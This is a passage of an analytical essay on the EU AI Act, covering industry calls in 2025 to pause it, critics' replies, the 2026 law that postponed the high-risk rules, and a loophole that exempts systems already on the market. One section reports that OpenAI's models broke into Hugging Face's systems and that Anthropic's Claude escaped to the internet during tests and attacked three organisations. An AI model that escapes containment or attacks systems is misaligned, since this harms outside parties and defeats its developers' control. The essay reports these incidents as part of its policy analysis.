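By the summer of 2025, many companies wanted to postpone the rules. Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish health company Kry, drafted an open letter after Sweden's prime minister called for a halt. Signatories included leading figures at the AI start-ups Lovable, Synthesia and Legora. Sifted published the letter on 30 June in *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Julia Elf, who cofounded a newer company with Schildt, told Sifted that large firms could afford lawyers and compliance staff but start-ups might leave Europe.

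In a letter on 3 July, 46 chief executives then asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules and those for general-purpose models. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised the letter, now lists 58 names. Few of the companies develop general-purpose models. Mistral does, but for others on the list, such as the supermarket chain Carrefour, the puzzle maker Ravensburger and the sugar producer Südzucker, the high-risk rules mattered far more than those for general-purpose models.

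Caroli and Uuk (2025) answered both letters on 10 July in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, a few hours before the Commission published the Code. Caroli had advised Benifei for ten years and was by then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Risto Uuk is head of EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, which, as the article discloses, took part in drafting the Code.

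The founders had complained that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". Caroli and Uuk replied that the rules did exist, in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. The Code was only a voluntary aid, and companies could comply with the Act without it. They also wrote that companies had known the date since the Act's publication in June 2024. It was published in July 2024, which still gave companies more than a year's notice.

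Their third reason was that the strictest duties fell on a handful of companies that already did much of what was in the Code. Many had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit and had published safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry best practice. This is a good answer to the charge that the safety chapter was unworkable. It doesn't cover transparency and copyright, where Caroli and Uuk concede that the companies' published frameworks fell short. It also doesn't address how a smaller developer with no such framework could comply.

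Industry groups replied that they needed clearer rules and more time. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in June, called the Act's obligations unclear and its framework incomplete. After the Code appeared, the technology trade group CCIA Europe complained in a press release, which Andrews quotes, that companies were still "left in the dark" and needed a fair period to comply. The complaint had some merit. The claim that "the compliance tools are ready" was somewhat overstated, because the Code had arrived only three weeks before the duties began and the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on which companies counted as providers.

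Still, no company faced a fine for another year, and Caroli and Uuk expected regulators to begin with dialogue. For general-purpose models, that seems enough to make up for the late guidance. Some of industry's other arguments did not apply to the rules for these models. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia warned Sifted that member states would enforce different rules. That could happen with high-risk systems but not with general-purpose models, because only the Commission enforces the rules for them.

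Caroli and Uuk say little about the high-risk rules, although the chief executives had asked to postpone them too. Later that year, Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* reported that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, thought the Code and the guidelines had clarified developers' responsibilities but wanted a pause for high-risk systems. The law of 2026 took much the same approach.

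Caroli and Uuk also accused industry of "propaganda", citing Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who signed the July letter three months after saying that regulation was not Europe's problem. Nemitz and Oueslati give a fuller version of his remark, in which he saw market fragmentation and slow adoption as the key problems, a view that is compatible with wanting more time.

### Whether the Act was worth defending

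Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, had warned on 3 June that the whole Act was at risk. *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* (Lazaro Cabrera, 2025) called "simplification" a "dangerous misnomer" for deregulation. The Commission had indicated that it would start with reporting duties, but she argued that these include reports of serious incidents, which may be how regulators first learn of a harm that earlier checks missed. She cited as a precedent an EU package on corporate sustainability, which the Commission had presented as a way to remove overlaps. In her view, the package stripped the laws of their purpose after the Commission consulted a select group dominated by industry.

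She thought the Act was already too lenient in places. For example, a company can decide that its system is not high-risk, even though it meets the listed criteria, without notifying a regulator. This is accurate, but her article leaves out that Article 49 of the Act as adopted also required the company to register the system in an EU database. Her main forecast held up when, five months later, the Commission proposed amending the Act.

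Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, had been less sure in February that deregulation was the plan. Daniel Mügge is a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, and Leevi Saari was a doctoral student there and a fellow at the AI Now Institute. They asked whether Europe was capitulating to President Trump or adapting to new conditions, but did not settle on an answer. One camp in Brussels wanted looser rules so that European companies could compete, while another wanted to reduce dependence on American technology, for example by favouring European suppliers in public purchasing. Inertia hampered both camps. They argued that the Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive because too few people would fight for it, not as part of a coordinated retreat.

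Their account explains that much of the pressure came from Europe, which Nemitz and Oueslati leave out by focusing on American companies. The July letter came from the chief executives of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, and Poland and Sweden also wanted a delay. The US government applied pressure too. Kroet reported that its mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code.

Caterina Rodelli of Access Now and Sarah Chander of the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice argued in *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality* (7 August 2025) that the Act had been inadequate from the start and that its exceptions allow police and migration authorities to keep using abusive surveillance. They listed predictive policing, risk scores for migrants and emotion recognition, along with a national security exemption that governments can invoke.

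They are mostly right about the law, and they describe it far more accurately than Bologa did. For instance, the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Predictive policing is a more mixed case, because the Act prohibits using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. They go too far in writing that European legislators "ratified" Austria's use of facial recognition on climate activists and Hungary's use of it at Pride marches, because leaving a practice off a list of bans doesn't authorise it, and data protection law still applies.

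The writers who criticised industry wanted different things. Caroli and Uuk defended a compromise they thought companies had already weakened, and even called the developers-only workshops "understandable" because developers would have to carry out the rules. Nemitz and Oueslati thought giving developers this access damaged the Code's legitimacy, but they shared industry's goal of faster AI adoption and argued that strict rules would help by making the risks insurable. Rodelli and Chander rejected that kind of bargain, writing, "This is not a fight for the best version of the AI Act." They called instead for stronger bans on mass surveillance and an end to public money for it.

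## Interviews and news reports, checked against what happened

Ramsha Jahangir, an editor at Tech Policy Press, interviewed two people who knew the Brussels negotiations well in the summer of 2025, while the opinion writers argued about delaying the Act. Both made forecasts specific enough to check. Later news reports by Jahangir and the freelance journalist Joana Soares covered the law that postponed part of the Act.

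### Zenner on a short delay

In *Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty, and More*, Jahangir (2025) asked Kai Zenner whether the Act would ever take full effect. Zenner, the adviser to Axel Voss who had witnessed the 2023 walkout, accepted a "very, very small and targeted delay". He opposed reopening the Act's political decisions, which a strong majority had supported.

His reasons were practical. Voss's centre-right group, the European People's Party, had warned during the negotiations that national authorities, companies and standards bodies could not all be ready in one or two years. Zenner wanted the Commission to admit that its AI Office was short of capacity too. He suggested it could, for example, ask for six more months before enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. He feared that without a clear explanation, other countries would conclude that Europe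 no longer believed in its own law.

The legislators went further than Zenner wanted. They postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses, such as hiring, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. They also changed the substance of the law, for example by adding two bans and weakening the duty to make sure staff understand AI. Some of the pressure came from Zenner's own political group. Its negotiator, Arba Kokalari, told Parliament, "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's press release on the vote. But the legislators did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, the one area where Zenner had suggested a length of time.

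He had also proposed an independent agency to enforce the EU's digital laws. The legislators instead gave more power to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. They required "adequate resources" for it, but left the amount to the ordinary budget procedure.

### What Bertuzzi expected

A month later, three days after the Code of Practice came out, Jahangir (2025), in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, interviewed Luca Bertuzzi, who had moved from Euractiv to the regulatory news service MLex. Bertuzzi said that politicians who had once presented the Act as a model for the world now worried that Europe was falling behind. The voluntary code mattered so much to the Commission, he explained, because signatures from the leading developers would be the best evidence that the Act did not obstruct innovation.

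The Commission therefore offered signatories leniency. Bertuzzi said the Commission first suggested a grace period in private meetings with developers and acknowledged the offer only after press reports. Refusing to sign would mean "putting a target on your back".

He was too suspicious about the template for public summaries of training data. Officials had hinted that it might miss the 2 August deadline, and he suspected they would release it in mid-August, when much of Europe is on holiday. The Commission published it in July. His explanation of why the template was sensitive is still useful. He said that copyright holders struggle to prove that a developer used their work, and that even a summary could help them in court, including in the United States.

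He thought the high-risk rules would most likely be paused for about a year. The eventual delay was a year for regulated products and 16 months for the listed uses. He was less accurate about the procedure, expecting member states' representatives to discuss options in September and ministers to approve one in October. Changing the dates took a new law, which the EU completed the following July. He also said the debate about a pause concerned late technical standards, not unprepared public authorities. The legislators later gave both as reasons, which was closer to Zenner's explanation.

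Bertuzzi called letting companies sign only parts of the Code "the last card" the Commission would play. He reasoned that if developers could choose, they might all drop the copyright or safety chapter and make it meaningless. The Commission did accept a partial signature from xAI, but most other leading American developers signed in full, so the Commission didn't need partial signing to save the Code from failure.

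His last forecast, on enforcement, was that the Commission could start asking companies for information in September 2025 and open full investigations once its powers began in August 2026. He doubted how far it would follow through, because it had not enforced its other digital laws very forcefully. According to Mätzler, the AI Office made its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, almost a year after the earliest date Bertuzzi had mentioned.

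### The first test of enforcement

The Commission's first known test case concerns two companies that signed the whole Code. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the incidents, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. Bertuzzi covered the inquiry in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

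On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the report, in which unnamed people familiar with the matter said proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, Bertuzzi was right that the Commission would begin using its powers soon after it got them, but there was no confirmed formal investigation.

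OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code, but incidents still drew attention to them. This doesn't disprove Bertuzzi's account of the grace period, because that period covered the Code's early months and the incidents would probably have drawn attention to any developer.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument seems plausible, especially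 for a model already on the market, but no court has ruled on it.

### From leaked drafts to the adopted law

Jahangir (2025) reported on leaked drafts in *EU Set the Global Standard on Privacy and AI* on 10 November 2025, nine days before the Commission proposed its changes. Her article says the Act "entered into force earlier this year", but it entered into force on 1 August 2024. She may have been thinking of the bans and the duties on general-purpose models, which began to apply in February and August 2025 respectively. The article also says the Act would apply fully in 2026, but under the original schedule the last rules were due to start in August 2027.

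The drafts matched the proposal fairly closely but the final law less closely. The table draws on summaries of the proposal from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation; Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog; and *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS. The last column follows the European Union's official text.

| Subject | Leaked drafts, as Jahangir reported them | Proposal of 19 November 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
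|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | One-year grace period | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, with a final deadline | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | No penalties until August 2027 | Systems on the market before August 2026 have until 2 February 2027 | The same systems have until 2 December 2026 |
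| Systems in a listed use that the company itself judges not to be high-risk | No registration | No registration | Registration stays, with less information required |

Jahangir reported that civil society groups found the change to registration among the most alarming, because a company could exempt itself without notifying anyone. The Commission did propose this change, but Parliament and the Council kept the requirement for an entry in the public database. A company must also document its reasons for claiming the exemption before selling the system and show them to national authorities on request.

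Jahangir describes the grace period as a delay for companies using high-risk systems, then says it would particularly benefit companies that had already released generative AI. Those are different groups, because most chatbots are not high-risk systems and the extra time for existing generative systems was for marking their output. The article also mentions "a new EU AI office", but the AI Office already existed and the proposal only gave it more to do.

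Much of the article is about data protection, including a plan to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. That plan could matter a lot to developers of general-purpose models, but it was not part of the law adopted in 2026. Parliament was still working on a separate data protection proposal when it voted on the AI changes in June.

### How the negotiators reached a deal

The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament preferred fixed dates to the Commission's flexible ones. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that all three institutions had accepted the new dates by the last scheduled round of talks on 28 April.

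The talks failed anyway, after 12 hours. Foo (2026), in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*, reported that some governments and lawmakers wanted to exempt industries that already had their own product safety laws. Opponents feared this would leave gaps, because those laws mostly lacked AI-specific requirements. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said European companies that had prepared for the rules now faced "regulatory chaos". Without a deal, the rules for listed uses would have taken effect on 2 August.

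The negotiators agreed on 7 May. The European Commission said in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the new dates would allow technical standards to be ready before the rules applied. A narrow compromise on products moved machinery out of most of the Act, on condition that the Commission write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Toys and medical devices stayed in, but the Commission can relax particular duties where an existing product law protects people at least as well.

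Parliament approved the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

It also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban began on 2 December 2026 and covers systems designed to produce such material, as well as systems that can foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards.

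### What changed for general-purpose models

The postponement, the registration rules and the treatment of machinery concern only high-risk systems. The duties that Articles 53 and 55 place on developers of general-purpose models did not change, and neither did their dates. Anyone who heard in 2026 that the EU had "paused the AI Act" could easily have missed this.

Besides the changes to codes of practice, two others affect these developers directly. They may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias in a model. The law also now lists AI models among the components whose suppliers must make a written agreement with the maker of a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the maker needs to comply, and suppliers that break this rule can be fined. For example, a developer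 whose language model goes into hiring software would have to agree with the software company on what information to share. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this rule unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

The AI Office also now supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, as well as most systems that a company builds on its own model. It can inspect these companies' premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that obstruct it. These powers over AI systems are separate from the Commission's powers over the models.

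### How delay lets some systems escape

In April, before the deal, Soares (2026) reported in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the delay could leave some sensitive systems outside the rules permanently. Article 111 exempts a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start, unless its design later changes significantly. The later the rules start, the more systems can get onto the market first. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament, called this "a loophole" and warned that it encouraged companies to release their riskiest products early.

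Laura Caroli, the former parliamentary adviser, gave Soares the example of hiring software. Suppose that in November 2027 a company starts selling a program that ranks job applicants, and never significantly changes it. Under the old deadline, the high-risk rules would already have been in force for 15 months, and the company would have had to meet them before the first sale. Under the new deadline, the rules start on 2 December 2027, after the first sale, so the program is exempt.

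| Hiring program | Rules start 2 August 2026 | Rules start 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First sale June 2026, no significant change | Exempt | Exempt |
| First sale November 2027, no significant change | Must comply from first sale | Exempt |
| First sale November 2027, significant redesign in 2029 | Must comply from first sale | Must comply from the redesign |
| First sale November 2027, intended for public authorities | Must comply from first sale | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
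| First sale January 2028 | Must comply from first sale | Must comply from first sale |

The exemption also covers later copies, because it depends on when the company sold the first unit of that type and model. An employer could therefore buy the same program in 2032 without its maker ever having met the high-risk rules. The Act's bans would still apply, as would data protection and anti-discrimination law.

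Soares gives the wrong date for public authorities. The article says systems intended for them must comply from 31 December 2030, but Article 111(2) sets the deadline at 2 August 2030. The December date comes from Article 111(1), which covers the EU's own large databases for borders, visas and asylum.

The legal argument is otherwise sound, though its practical effect is hard to predict. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares that "a large part" of the high-risk systems released before December 2027 would never have to comply, but he gave no estimate. Companies often update software, and a major redesign would end the exemption. But the rule also gives them a reason to keep an old design when a safer one is available.

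### Lobbying and late standards

Soares also cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two groups that had investigated the Code. They found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. This is evidence of unequal access, but it can't show that business groups got the delay they wanted, because the figures don't cover what people discussed or whether anyone changed their mind. Some imbalance is also normal, since there are more businesses than campaign groups and businesses have to carry out most of the rules.

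The groups gave a more informative account of one consultation, where they said officials used an electronic poll to ask a room of mostly industry representatives which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". That wording encourages requests for weaker rules and leaves little room to defend the existing ones. But the account doesn't show which answers made it into the final law.

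In the law's recitals, the legislators justified the delay on grounds that don't depend on lobbying: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, an analysis by the American law firm MoFo, the committee drafting the standards had indicated that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after the old deadline. Bertuzzi had told Jahangir that a good standard can take up to four years, while the Act allowed two. A company could have complied without the standards, but with less certainty about what regulators would accept.

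Late standards are a good reason to start the rules later, but a much weaker reason to exempt more systems permanently. The original Article 111 exempted systems on the market before 2 August 2026, and legislators could have kept that date while moving the start of the rules. The hiring program from November 2027 would then have had to comply once the rules began. Instead, the Commission proposed moving both dates, and Parliament and the Council agreed. They explained in the recitals that companies needed enough time and clear rules for products already on sale, but a temporary grace period could have provided both.
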